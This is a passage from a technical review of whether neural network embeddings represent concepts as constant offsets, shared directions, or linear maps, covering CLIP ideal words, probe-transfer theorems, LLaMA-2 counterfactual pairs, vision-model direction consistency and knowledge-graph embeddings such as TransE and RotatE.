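Here p is the distribution over captions and images that the model defines. If f(red, car) = u₀ + u(red) + u(car), then p(red, car, y) is a product of three factors, one that depends only on the image y, one on the image and the colour, and one on the image and the object. Colour and object are therefore conditionally independent given the image, so once the image is fixed, knowing which object the caption names does not change the probability of its colour. If an image makes "red" 80% likely and "car" 90% likely among the captions in the grid, "red car" must be 72% likely.

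Trager and colleagues proved that the reverse also holds, provided that the image embeddings span the space. If colour and object are conditionally independent given every image, then f(z) and its additive approximation have the same inner product with every image embedding. The two vectors must therefore be equal, by the same last step as in the word2vec proof. The spanning assumption is again mild, because there are far more images than dimensions.

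Conditional independence is much harder to satisfy. It requires the odds of "green" against "red" to be the same for every object. A photograph of a greenhouse may make "green house" much more likely than "red house" without making "green car" more likely than "red car". A photograph of a red car beside a blue house also breaks the condition, because the more likely colour depends on the object. The condition applies even to captions that fit an image very badly, although training does little to constrain the ratio between two tiny probabilities.

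Two further results by Trager and colleagues rely on rankings rather than exact probabilities. Suppose that, for a given image, the most likely colour is the same whichever object the caption names, and the most likely object is the same whichever colour it names. The additive approximations then select the same caption as the original embeddings. Ideal words can therefore classify images as well as full captions even if the embeddings are not sums, so good classification is fairly weak evidence for constant offsets.

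The other result requires a stronger assumption, that for image embeddings in every possible direction, the whole ranking of colours is independent of the object and the whole ranking of objects is independent of the colour. The caption embeddings must then be exactly additive. The green-minus-red differences for cars and for houses have inner products of the same sign with every possible vector, so they must point the same way. The same argument applies to the car-minus-house differences for the two colours. The four captions therefore form a quadrilateral whose opposite sides are parallel, which is a parallelogram unless all four points lie on one line.

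If two concepts each keep a shared direction when the other one changes, and the two directions differ, then both concepts have constant offsets within the grid of their combinations. The trapezoids that Ri and colleagues found among word vectors don't meet this condition, because only one of the two concepts has a shared direction. But CLIP doesn't have to satisfy the ranking condition, because the embeddings of real images don't point in every direction.

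### What ideal words achieved in 2023

Trager and colleagues tested ideal words on ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP, using two collections of photographs, each photograph labelled with an attribute and an object. MIT-States combines 115 adjectives with 245 nouns, and UT Zappos combines 16 attributes with 12 types of shoe. The usual method embeds a caption for every pair and selects the caption that best matches the image.

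They compared this method with two others that score the attribute and the object separately. "Real words" uses captions that mention only one of the two, such as "image of a car". "Ideal words" uses averages over the full captions. For MIT-States, both need only 360 vectors, compared with 28,175 for the full captions. The table gives the share of images for which each method found the correct pair:

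| | Full captions | Real words | Ideal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 7.7% | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| UT Zappos | 12.4% | 8.4% | 10.8% |

On MIT-States, ideal words did better than the full-caption embeddings they approximate. Averaging may have removed oddities of individual captions, many of which describe pairs that never occur in the test images. On UT Zappos, full captions identified the correct pair more often, although ideal words identified the correct attribute more often (19.2% compared with 17.1%). All these accuracies are low, but a random guess at the pair would be right only one time in 28,175 on MIT-States and one time in 192 on UT Zappos.

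They also used averaging to reduce CLIP's reliance on irrelevant features. The Waterbirds collection shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water, and CLIP makes many more mistakes on some combinations than others. Averaging each bird's caption over several backgrounds reduced the gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst combination from 39.1 to 23.3 percentage points. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and the irrelevant feature is gender, the gap fell from 14.9 to 1.6 points. A more elaborate method by Ching-Yao Chuang and colleagues did better on Waterbirds (a gap of 15.7 points) but worse on CelebA (10.1). Averaging over backgrounds would cancel much of their influence even if birds and backgrounds interacted, so these gains don't show that the embeddings are exact sums.

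Trager and colleagues used an offset more directly in a retrieval task on DeepFashion2. The task was to find a photograph of a particular item of clothing, given five example images of it and a description of the scene. They took the text embedding of a sentence such as "A person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch", subtracted the average image embedding of shirts in general, and added the average image embedding of the particular shirt. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 when the correct image always comes first and 50 when it always comes second. The method scored 37.0, compared with 28.4 for PALAVRA, a system that trains a new word for each item.

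Subtracting the vector for shirts in general was essential, since the score fell to 22.1 without it. This supports the idea that the difference between one shirt and shirts in general is similar across scenes, and even across images and text. But CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the space, so part of the gain may come from the subtraction preventing the added image vector from pulling the query out of the text region.

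The "green house" case shows most clearly what the sums leave out. Trager and colleagues computed ideal words for five colours and four objects and gave the results to Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text embeddings. With the ordinary prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" affected the meaning of "green". Given the sum of u₀, "green" and "house", the program drew green-coloured houses. When the researchers computed "green" only from its use with "house", increasing its weight made the pictures look more like greenhouses.

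Ideal words for colours also worked with objects from a separate set, though the object vectors had to be doubled to keep the objects centred in the picture. A third factor, for the setting, worked for "on the beach" and "on a street" but failed for "underwater" and "in a volcano". These results come from a small number of pictures and concern the text encoder's output before its final layer, so they are only indirect evidence about CLIP's final embeddings.

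### Additivity before any training

A control in the 2023 paper used a text encoder with random weights. The encoder's embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a blue house" still formed roughly parallel shapes, although it had learned nothing about colours or objects. When captions share a word, the encoder's inputs partly overlap, and a transformer, the type of network in CLIP's text encoder, tends to preserve that overlap in its output even before training. Some of the additivity in CLIP's caption embeddings therefore comes from the architecture and from how the researchers built the prompts.

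Trager and colleagues also measured the average squared distance between each embedding and its additive approximation. These errors have to be compared with how widely the embeddings are spread, because untrained embeddings lie close together:

| | Error, trained | Spread, trained | Error, untrained | Spread, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| UT Zappos | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

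The spread is the average squared distance between pairs of embeddings. Relative to the spread, the trained encoder has the smaller error on both collections. However, the table lists an error of 0.10 with a spread of 0.14, and one of those values can't be right as described. Replacing every embedding with the overall average is an additive approximation with an error of about half the spread, so the best additive approximation can't have a larger error than that. The table therefore gives only a rough indication of how much training adds.

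The 2024 paper separated the effects of architecture and data more cleanly. Trager and colleagues trained small transformers to predict a target symbol from two input symbols, each with ten possible values, and tracked the interaction terms during training. In one version, the inputs were conditionally independent given the target, and the embeddings were roughly additive from the start and stayed so.

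In another version, the researchers shuffled the pairs so that the independent factors no longer matched the separate input symbols. The embeddings were not additive in those factors at first but became additive during training. When the data had no independent factors, the embeddings started out roughly additive in the input symbols and lost this additivity during training. So additivity can reflect the structure of the data in a trained network, but not in an untrained one.

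CLIP can be tested similarly with captions that share no words, such as "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", or the names of countries and their capitals. The trained encoder produced approximate parallelograms for both sets, and the untrained encoder did not. These parallelograms must therefore come from training, as they do in word2vec, though the comparison relies on plots of a few chosen examples. Trager and colleagues also found larger errors for grids that contained idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple", as we would expect if training makes the embeddings reflect how words are used together.

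### Sums of image embeddings

Images avoid the problem of repeated words, because no group of pixels stands for "red" in every picture. But a photograph of a red car also shows a road, the lighting and the details of that particular car, and many combinations of attributes and objects have few photographs or none. *Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such noisy and incomplete data.

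Their method also takes account of the fact that CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1. The embeddings lie on a sphere, and adding two vectors generally gives a point off the sphere. Berasi and colleagues therefore do the addition in a tangent space, which is a flat space that touches the sphere at one point. They choose the point μ with the smallest total squared distance to the embeddings, measured along the surface. An embedding x then becomes the tangent vector

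t = θ (x − (μ · x) μ) / ‖x − (μ · x) μ‖, where θ = arccos(μ · x)

This vector points from μ towards x, and its length is the angle between them. The vector for "red" is an average of the tangent vectors of all the red images, with more weight on images that match their captions well. To predict the embedding of an unseen pair, the method adds the vectors for the attribute and the object and maps the result back to the sphere.

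On a circle, the tangent vector is an angle. If "red" corresponds to 20° and "car" to 30°, "red car" is at 50°. Adding "red" always adds the same 20° offset in the tangent space, so on the circle it is a rotation. The vector difference between the points before and after that rotation depends on the starting point. Trager and colleagues proved a more general link between additive decompositions and linear maps that rearrange the values of one factor.

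In tests, Berasi and colleagues found that image embeddings can be decomposed in this way, and that their method classified attribute-object pairs better than a version that ignores the curvature. These results support additivity only after a change of coordinates, which is a weaker property than a constant offset in the original space.

In *Compositionality with Primitives*, Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) extended the method to models with other geometries. DINOv2, which learns from images alone, has a flat embedding space. MERU and HyCoCLIP have hyperbolic spaces, which curve the opposite way from a sphere and suit tree-like hierarchies. In these spaces, general concepts lie near the origin and specific ones lie further out.

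Vaish and colleagues compared three ways to recognise a pair. They matched the image with a full caption, with the sum of the attribute and object vectors, or with each of the two vectors separately. For the separate method, they added the cosine similarity between the image and the attribute vector to the cosine similarity between the image and the object vector. The results for MIT-States combine accuracy on pairs with and without example images by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either accuracy is low:

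| Model | Space | Full captions | Summed vectors | Separate vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Sphere | 8.0% | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| DINOv2 | Flat | 3.0% | 6.6% | 8.2% |
| CLIP-B | Sphere | 4.6% | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| MERU-B | Hyperbolic | 4.7% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| HyCoCLIP-B | Hyperbolic | 5.3% | 4.3% | 7.9% |

In the two hyperbolic models, sums did worse than captions. CLIP-B has the same architecture and training images, so the geometry probably matters. Vaish and colleagues concluded that recognising unseen pairs does not require building an embedding for the pair.

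The difference between the last two columns matters for how concepts are represented. The separate method finds the best attribute and the best object independently. It works if images of sliced things tend to lie in one direction from the average and images of bananas in another, even if the embedding of a sliced banana isn't near the sum of the two vectors. Its success therefore supports linear readability more than additivity. The comparison with captions is also uneven, because only the attribute and object vectors come from labelled example images.

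The results varied widely between collections. On Clothing16K, which shows only clothes, the summed vectors of CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 58.8%, far below the 91.7% for captions and the 92.2% for separate vectors. On UT Zappos, sums did better than separate vectors in all five models. Vaish and colleagues attribute this exception to the narrow range of the shoe images, in which materials are closely tied to types of shoe. After they rescaled the embeddings to spread them more evenly, separate averages computed on the sphere or hyperbolic surface itself (or in flat space for DINOv2) did best by the same measure.

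### Whether generalisation requires sums

The experiments with ideal words show what some networks do. The theorem by Uselis and colleagues concerns what a network must do: if linear probes are to generalise reliably to new combinations of concepts, the embeddings must be sums. It rests on three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination of values, there is some point in the embedding space that the probes would classify as that combination.
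- Transferability: probes trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all combinations correctly.
- Stability: probes trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

Transferability implies divisibility. The theorem applies to k concepts with two values each and to probes trained by gradient descent with the usual logistic loss. The permitted training sets can be either all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or all sets that consist of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. In both cases, the offsets of different concepts must also be at right angles.

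The proof uses the known result that this kind of training moves the probe's boundary towards the position farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. If the probe must be the same for every permitted training set, all the examples must be the same distance from the boundary. Changing one concept then can't change an embedding's distance from another concept's boundary, and each concept has a constant offset.

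Without stability, transferability does not guarantee that a concept has a constant offset. Suppose that a concept moves the embedding from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in one context and from (0, 1) to (1.2, 1) in another. The two shifts have the same direction but different lengths. With two concepts, any three of the four points form a permitted training set, and a probe trained on them classifies the fourth correctly for both the concept and the context. The embeddings therefore satisfy transferability.

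But the boundary depends on which point the training data lack. If they lack (1.2, 1), the probe for the concept has its boundary at 0.5 on the first coordinate. If they lack (1, 0), the boundary is at 0.6. The two probes disagree about an input whose first coordinate is 0.55, which violates stability. So in this example, stability is what rules out a shared direction of varying length.

Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealisation that real systems may meet only approximately. A small shift in the boundary does not matter to someone who only needs correct answers on the combinations that occur. The theorem therefore does not show that every network that generalises well must represent concepts as constant offsets. It also assumes the embeddings stay fixed while the probes change, whereas real encoders learn their embeddings from one particular dataset.

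They then measured how close pretrained models come to the ideal, using models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families and three collections of images in which the concepts vary systematically. SigLIP, like CLIP, is trained on images and text. They kept only the part of each embedding that linear probes use, and rescaled it so that a few dominant directions could not determine the result. Sums of one vector per concept explained about 40% to 60% of the remaining variation. For an untrained network, the figure was 12% to 42%, depending on the collection. Training thus increases additivity in images as well, but much of the variation is not additive, even in the selected part of the embedding.

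The directions show a similar pattern. In the pretrained models, the average cosine similarity between directions for the same concept was 0.53 to 0.55, or an angle of about 57°. Between directions for different concepts it was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained network. The pretrained models therefore come closer to the right angles that the theorem requires between different concepts than to constant offsets for the same concept.

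Models with more additive embeddings also generalised better. Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Accuracy rose with the share of variation that the sums explained, and the untrained network had low values on both measures. This correlation fits the theorem, but it doesn't establish that additivity causes better generalisation, because better training could improve both.

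## The case for shared directions of varying length

Many concepts come in degrees. A carpet can be slightly dirty or filthy, and a review can be lukewarm or glowing. A shared direction can represent these differences because the distance along it can vary with the strength of the concept or with the context, while a constant offset has a fixed length.

### Features with adjustable strengths

Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised this view in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which describes the features of an input as directions in a network's activation space, the space of its internal embeddings. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, write it as

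h = b + Σᵢ xᵢWᵢ

Here h is the embedding, b is a fixed baseline vector, Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the coefficient xᵢ is the strength of that feature in the input. Suppose b is (1, 1), the direction for "carpet" is (0, 1) and the direction for "dirty" is (1, 0). A clean carpet, with a coefficient of 1 for "carpet" and 0 for "dirty", is at (1, 2). A slightly dirty carpet, with a coefficient of 1 for "dirty", is at (2, 2), and a filthy one, with a coefficient of 3, is at (4, 2).

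If a change affects only the coefficient of feature i, the embedding moves by

h′ − h = (xᵢ′ − xᵢ)Wᵢ

All such moves lie along Wᵢ, so the feature has a shared direction. It has a constant offset only if xᵢ′ − xᵢ is the same in every context, for example because the coefficient is always 0 or 1. In the additive decompositions of CLIP's captions, the coefficient is 0 or 1 because a caption either contains the word "red" or doesn't.

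A change can also affect several coefficients at once. Dirt may be grease in a kitchen and algae in a pool. The moves from clean to dirty then share a "dirty" component but differ in the others, so the concept has neither a constant offset nor a shared direction.

The formula alone excludes very little, because with enough directions a sum of this form can match any embedding. A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition, and different lists of coefficients can then produce the same embedding. Researchers can test the claim by choosing a concept, collecting pairs of inputs that differ in it, and comparing how the embedding changes between the two inputs in each pair.

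### Counterfactual pairs in a language model's last layer

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out such a claim for the last layer of a language model. There the model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x). It also has an output vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary, and the probability of the next word is

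P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

In their framework, a concept is anything about the output that can change while the rest stays the same, such as its language or the gender of the person it describes. The counterfactual pairs are pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen". Gender has a linear representation if there is one vector v such that

γ(queen) − γ(king) = αv

and likewise for every other pair, with α > 0. The factor α may differ from pair to pair. Requiring α to be positive makes this the stricter form of the shared-direction claim.

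Park and colleagues used this definition to connect three ideas: that a concept's word pairs differ along one line, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. The connection to probes takes one step. Dividing the probabilities of the two words and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x) · v

The vector v therefore gives the weights of a probe that works for every pair, and α determines how strongly the probe's output, λ(x) · v, affects each pair's odds. If λ(x) · v = 2, the odds in favour of the feminine word are about 7.4 to 1 for a pair with α = 1 and about 2.7 to 1 for a pair with α = 0.5.

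Changing the concept means adding another vector, u, to λ(x). This vector must have a positive dot product with v and be at right angles to the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language. Adding cu then raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by cα(u · v) and leaves the odds of the French "roi" over "king" unchanged. The same step has a larger effect on pairs with a larger α. So even if one vector changes a concept in every context, the word pairs need not have a constant offset.

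### The causal inner product and its critics

Training does not determine the angles between these vectors. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A, and every λ(x) by the transpose of A's inverse, the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the direction for gender is (1, 0) and the direction for language is (1, 1), so they are 45° apart. The matrix that takes (p, q) to (p − q, q) leaves gender at (1, 0) but moves language to (0, 1), at right angles to gender.

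Exact claims remain true after this change. The matrix maps equal differences to equal differences and αv to αAv, so a constant offset stays constant and a shared direction stays shared. Partial agreement can change, because the cosine between two non-parallel vectors depends on A. Yao and colleagues point out that, across the literature, the various "linear" claims don't require an inner product, but the cosines that researchers offer as evidence do.

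Park and colleagues settled the choice by requiring concepts that can vary freely of each other to be at right angles. They estimated this "causal inner product" as

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. This amounts to whitening the vectors, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. The estimate assumes that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing its language reveals nothing about its gender. The assumption still leaves one free number for each dimension, and they took the simplest option. With this inner product, u = Cov(γ)⁻¹v, so word pairs alone provide both the probe and the vector to add.

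They tested the theory on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts. Most came from a collection of analogy pairs, and others were differences between languages, such as French and Spanish. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from its other pairs and projected the pair's difference onto it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, these projections were clearly larger than those of 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. A projection combines the length of a difference with its angle, so we can't tell from these results how much α varied. The directions also worked as probes, and as steering vectors in examples such as the prompt "Long live the".

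The finding that different concepts are at right angles has drawn the most criticism. Randomly chosen directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the same right angles appear almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Lee and colleagues cite further work in which whitening alone made random vectors nearly perpendicular. Right angles between gender and language are therefore weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning. The objection doesn't affect the finding that pairs for a single concept point in similar directions, which is more striking if unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular.

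The proofs are also limited to the last layer, because they use the formula for P(y | x), which holds only there. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why. Park and colleagues left those layers to future work.

The method also needs concepts that have two values and can be illustrated by pairs of single words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept without such pairs, and notes that the words in one pair can differ in several concepts at once. Park, Choe and colleagues extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word refers to an animal, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025).

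### Consistency across kinds of image

Photographs rarely come in exact counterfactual pairs, so Sonthalia and colleagues constructed approximate pairs for ten concepts. For each concept, they used kinds of image that look very different, such as faces and hands for age, and the four kinds of picture for number described earlier.

Within each kind, they matched images with one value of the concept to images with the other, for example 100 handwritten twos to 100 handwritten threes. They chose the matching with the smallest total distance between partners in the model's embedding space. This assumes that images with nearby embeddings are alike in other respects, such as handwriting style.

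If Δₖ is the difference between the two embeddings in pair k, the consistency within one kind is the average over all n pairs of

cos(Δₖ, average of the other n − 1 differences)

Leaving out pair k prevents it from raising its own score. Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether a direction carries over by comparing each difference from one kind with the average difference from another. For a baseline, they replaced the pairs being tested with random pairs from all the images for that concept. They counted a direction as detectable if its average cosine was significantly above the baseline after correcting for multiple comparisons.

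Across the 46 vision models, directions were detectable within one kind of image in 99.1% of 2,530 tests, but across kinds in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests. The rate within kinds was at least 97.8% for every concept, while the rate across kinds varied greatly:

| Change | Detectable across kinds |
|---|---|
| Dog → horse | 99.3% |
| Young → old | 94.6% |
| Foggy → sunny | 85.5% |
| Ancient → modern | 81.7% |
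| Bright → dark | 77.2% |
| Ripe → unripe | 68.5% |
| Clean → dirty | 51.8% |
| Two → three | 46.9% |
| Cooked → raw | 44.7% |
| Dry → wet | 18.3% |

The overall figure gives more weight to concepts with many kinds of image, while a simple average of the ten rates is about 67%. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that directions carry over when the visual signs of a concept stay the same. A horse has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, but three fingers look nothing like the digit 3.

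A detectable direction can still be weak. The average difference equals the average embedding of the threes minus the average embedding of the twos, no matter how the images are paired. If these two averages differ at all, the individual differences will tend to point that way, and a large enough sample will detect it. The 99.1% figure therefore shows little more than a shift in the average embedding within each kind of image for almost every concept.

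For a vision transformer trained on labelled images, the average cosine for handwritten digits was 0.45, an angle of about 63°. The shared direction therefore accounts for only about 20% of a difference's squared length (0.45² ≈ 0.20), and the other 80% is specific to the pair. Much of that 80% may come from imperfect matching, since a two and a three written by different people also differ in slant and thickness. This result therefore doesn't rule out a constant offset for perfectly matched digits.

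The comparison across kinds is more damaging. These are the results for the change from two to three in five models:

| Model | Average cosine within a kind | Detectable across kinds | Average cosine where detectable across kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer | 0.45 to 0.59 | 4 of 12 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| MAE | 0.52 to 0.67 | 2 of 12 | 0.30 to 0.34 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 to 0.61 | 6 of 12 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
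| CLIP | 0.51 to 0.74 | 12 of 12 | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| SigLIP | 0.65 to 0.86 | 12 of 12 | 0.17 to 0.54 |

MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The supervised transformer has a direction for each kind of image, but no direction shared across kinds. Even its four detectable results correspond to angles of 87° or more. In CLIP, the direction for each kind of image transfers to every other kind, although the cosines are small.

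Imperfect matching also lowers the scores across kinds, by roughly the same factor as it lowers the score within the kind being tested. Dividing the score across kinds by the score within the kind therefore estimates the cosine between the average directions of the two kinds. In CLIP, the differences for fingers have an average cosine of 0.26 with the direction from digits and 0.74 with the direction from fingers, and 0.26 divided by 0.74 is 0.35. The reverse comparison, 0.23 divided by 0.66, also gives 0.35. The estimates for all pairs of kinds in CLIP range from about 0.15 to 0.41 (81° to 66°). The highest estimate in SigLIP is about 0.71 (45°), between dots and spheres.

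So poor matching does not explain why the directions differ. If the average offsets for fingers and digits in CLIP are equally long, adding the finger offset to the average handwritten two puts it about 14% farther from the average handwritten three than it started. Since a constant offset requires a shared direction, this concept has neither across these kinds of image.

Models whose directions were more consistent within each kind of image also tended to have more consistent directions across kinds, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.89 for the ten concepts. For the three concepts that Sonthalia and colleagues plotted, models with more consistent directions were also better at classifying one kind of image with a direction from another. This pattern suggests that stronger models develop more general directions, but it doesn't establish the cause.

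### How parallel directions are learned

Neuroscientists use the cosine between a concept's differences in two contexts to study the brain, and call it the parallelism score. Yang and colleagues derived how this score should develop while a network learns two concepts, such as shape and colour. Let s be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The average embedding for each combination is

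m + sS + cC + scI

where m is the overall average, S and C are the contributions of shape and colour, and I is their interaction. The square-minus-circle difference is 2(S + I) for red shapes and 2(S − I) for blue ones.

If I is zero, shape has a constant offset. If I points along S, the two differences have the same direction but different lengths. With I = 0.5S, for instance, the differences are 3S and S. If I is at right angles to S, the two differences have equal lengths but different directions, and the parallelism score is

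(1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = ‖I‖² / ‖S‖²

Yang and colleagues assumed that I is at right angles to S. Their theory explains when directions become parallel, but this assumption rules out parallel directions of different lengths. In this setting, a score of 1 means a constant offset.

They first solved the theory for a linear network with one hidden layer. At the end of training, ν in the hidden layer is the geometric mean of its values in the inputs and in the training targets:

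ν = √(ν_inputs × ν_targets)

Suppose ν is 0.25 in the inputs. If the network has to name the shape and the colour separately, ν_targets is 0 and the score reaches 1. If every combination has its own label, so that "red square" is a class unrelated to "red circle", ν_targets is 1, which makes ν 0.5 and the score only 1/3. Extra layers bring the result closer to the targets, so with four hidden layers the score would fall to about 0.14. The training task can therefore determine whether a network represents a concept the same way across contexts.

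When the starting weights are very small, the score comes close to 1 during training and can stay there a long time before it falls to its final value. A network may therefore have nearly parallel directions when training stops, even if longer training would make them less parallel.

Nonlinear networks behave somewhat differently. Yang and colleagues proved that two common types of nonlinearity can't bring a positive parallelism score closer to 1, and usually lower it. They checked this by removing the nonlinear step just before a chosen layer. In DINOv3, this raised the score for shape or left it unchanged in every layer.

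In the language model Gemma 4, the score rose for all 18 concepts tested, each a translation of words from one language to another. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average. The result supports the theory's prediction about nonlinearities, although the proof covers much simpler networks than those tested.

### Measurements of length

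Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can rule out a constant offset but can't confirm one. The word-vector study of trapezoids described earlier suggested that offset lengths often differ, but it measured them in the co-occurrence statistics rather than in the vectors.

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied direction and length in 23 language models. They put each of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word) and in five others that drew attention to something specific, such as the feelings the word evokes. If switching from the neutral sentence to one of the others produced a constant offset, it would move every word's representation by the same vector.

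The words moved in different directions. The line that captured the most variation in these moves accounted for only 7% to 15% of it. This alone is weak evidence against a common offset, because the standard method subtracts the average move before measuring variation. The angle between each word's move and the average direction better shows how much the moves have in common. The mean squared angle was between 0.43 and 0.75 square radians, which corresponds to a typical angle of 38° to 50°, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90° apart. The framing therefore has a substantial common direction, but each word deviates from it, and abstract words tended to deviate more than concrete ones.

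Hu and colleagues divided the length of each move by the length of the word's neutral embedding. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less by this measure, with rank correlations between −0.22 and −0.32 in the four models they compared. This doesn't by itself contradict a constant offset, because equal moves can have unequal relative lengths. A move of length 2 is 20% of an embedding of length 10 but 10% of one of length 20.

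In another test, which used absolute lengths, they predicted how a word would move in one model from the moves of other words in that model, giving more weight to words whose moves resembled its own in a second model. The predicted lengths correlated with the actual ones, but the correlations were near zero when the weights were shuffled. The absolute lengths therefore vary from word to word in a way that different models share, which a constant offset doesn't allow. But the directions vary too, so the results don't fit a strict shared direction either.

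Other work on language models also finds that context matters. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), the direction that most promoted a concept in one context was much less effective in another. In early layers, it was on average less than a tenth as aligned with the concept as the best local direction. *Representations in Motion* (2026) cites two studies in which directions for true and false statements did not always carry over to other phrasings.

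### Whether the hypothesis can be falsified

Results like these rarely settle the debate, because the linear representation hypothesis often has no fixed meaning. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples such as the circular arrangement of the days of the week in some language models have refuted the strong version. Most papers implicitly rely on the weak version, which no counterexample can refute because it allows some features to be nonlinear.

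Lee and colleagues propose that every claim specify a model, a layer, a feature and a set of test inputs. The result can depend on the choice of feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at classifying pieces as black or white, but 99% accurate at classifying them as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

The proposal also distinguishes whether a representation contains a feature from whether the network uses it. A representation counts as containing a feature if a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, plus a constant, predicts the feature with an error below a stated limit. This is a test of linear readability, so a concept could pass it without having a shared direction.

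A claim about shared directions would also need a limit on the angle between the moves, and a claim about constant offsets would need a limit on how much their lengths differ. Without such limits, any detectable alignment counts as support. For the change from two to three in CLIP, the directions for different kinds of image pass a test that requires cosines above 0, but every pair of kinds fails a test that requires cosines above 0.5.

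## The case for rotations, scalings and other linear maps within subspaces

Some relations return to their starting point when repeated, as moving to the next day of the week does after seven steps. A constant offset can't represent such a relation, because adding the same vector repeatedly moves a point further and further away. A rotation can, and this is the main theoretical argument for the view that changing a concept applies a linear map within a subspace. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but this arrangement is also compatible with constant offsets, so the two views differ less than they first seem to.

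### Relations that lead back to the start

Suppose one offset v represents "is married to". If a and b are the embeddings of two people married to each other, then b = a + v. Marriage is symmetric, so a = b + v as well. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a = a + 2v, so v = 0 and the two spouses must have the same embedding.

The same steps work for longer cycles. Let x₁, …, x₇ be the embeddings of Monday to Sunday, and suppose that one offset v leads from each day to the next. Adding the seven equations

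x₂ = x₁ + v, x₃ = x₂ + v, …, x₁ = x₇ + v

cancels all the embeddings and leaves 7v = 0, so v = 0. Allowing for errors doesn't help. The single offset that best fits the seven steps, by least squares, is their average, and seven steps that end where they began always average zero.

A shared direction also fails if every step must be a positive multiple of v, because the seven steps around the week must add up to zero, and positive multiples of v can do that only if v is zero. If negative multiples are allowed, seven evenly spaced points on a line meet the definition, with six steps of v from Monday to Sunday and one step of −6v back to Monday.

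Rotations have no such problem, because repeating one can bring every point back to where it started. A half-turn takes (x, y) to (−x, −y), and a second half-turn takes it back. A turn of 360/7 degrees moves each corner of a regular heptagon to the next, and seven of these turns return every point to its original position.

Operations that set a value cause a similar difficulty. Painting a red car red changes nothing, so an offset for "make it red" would have to be zero for cars that are already red. A projection, a linear map that has the same effect applied once or twice, solves this. If the first coordinate represents redness, projecting (x, y) to (0, y) and then adding (1, 0) gives (1, y) for any x.

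These proofs rule out a single offset for "next day" that works for every day. They do not refute the constant-offset claim as defined earlier, because that claim concerns a change between two particular values, such as Monday to Tuesday, and allows a different offset for Tuesday to Wednesday.

### Relations in knowledge graphs

The argument has been most influential in research on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as (Paris, capital of, France). In 2013 Antoine Bordes and colleagues introduced TransE, a model that learns a vector for each entity and an offset for each relation. Training brings h + r close to t for every true fact, where h, r and t are the vectors for the fact's three parts, in order. For a symmetric relation such as "is married to", the only exact solution in TransE is r = 0.

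Zhiqing Sun and colleagues replaced the offsets with rotations in RotatE (2019). Each coordinate of an entity is a complex number, which is a point in a plane, and a relation turns the point in plane j by an angle θⱼ:

tⱼ = hⱼ · exp(iθⱼ)

When a rotation represents a symmetric relation, every angle must be 0° or 180°. For a seven-step cycle, the angles must be multiples of 360/7 degrees. Reversing the sign of every angle gives the inverse relation, so "parent of" becomes "child of".

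DistMult, which Bishan Yang and colleagues proposed in 2014, uses scaling instead. A relation multiplies each coordinate of h by its own number rⱼ, and the model compares the result with t by an inner product. A fact's score is therefore

h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + h_d r_d t_d

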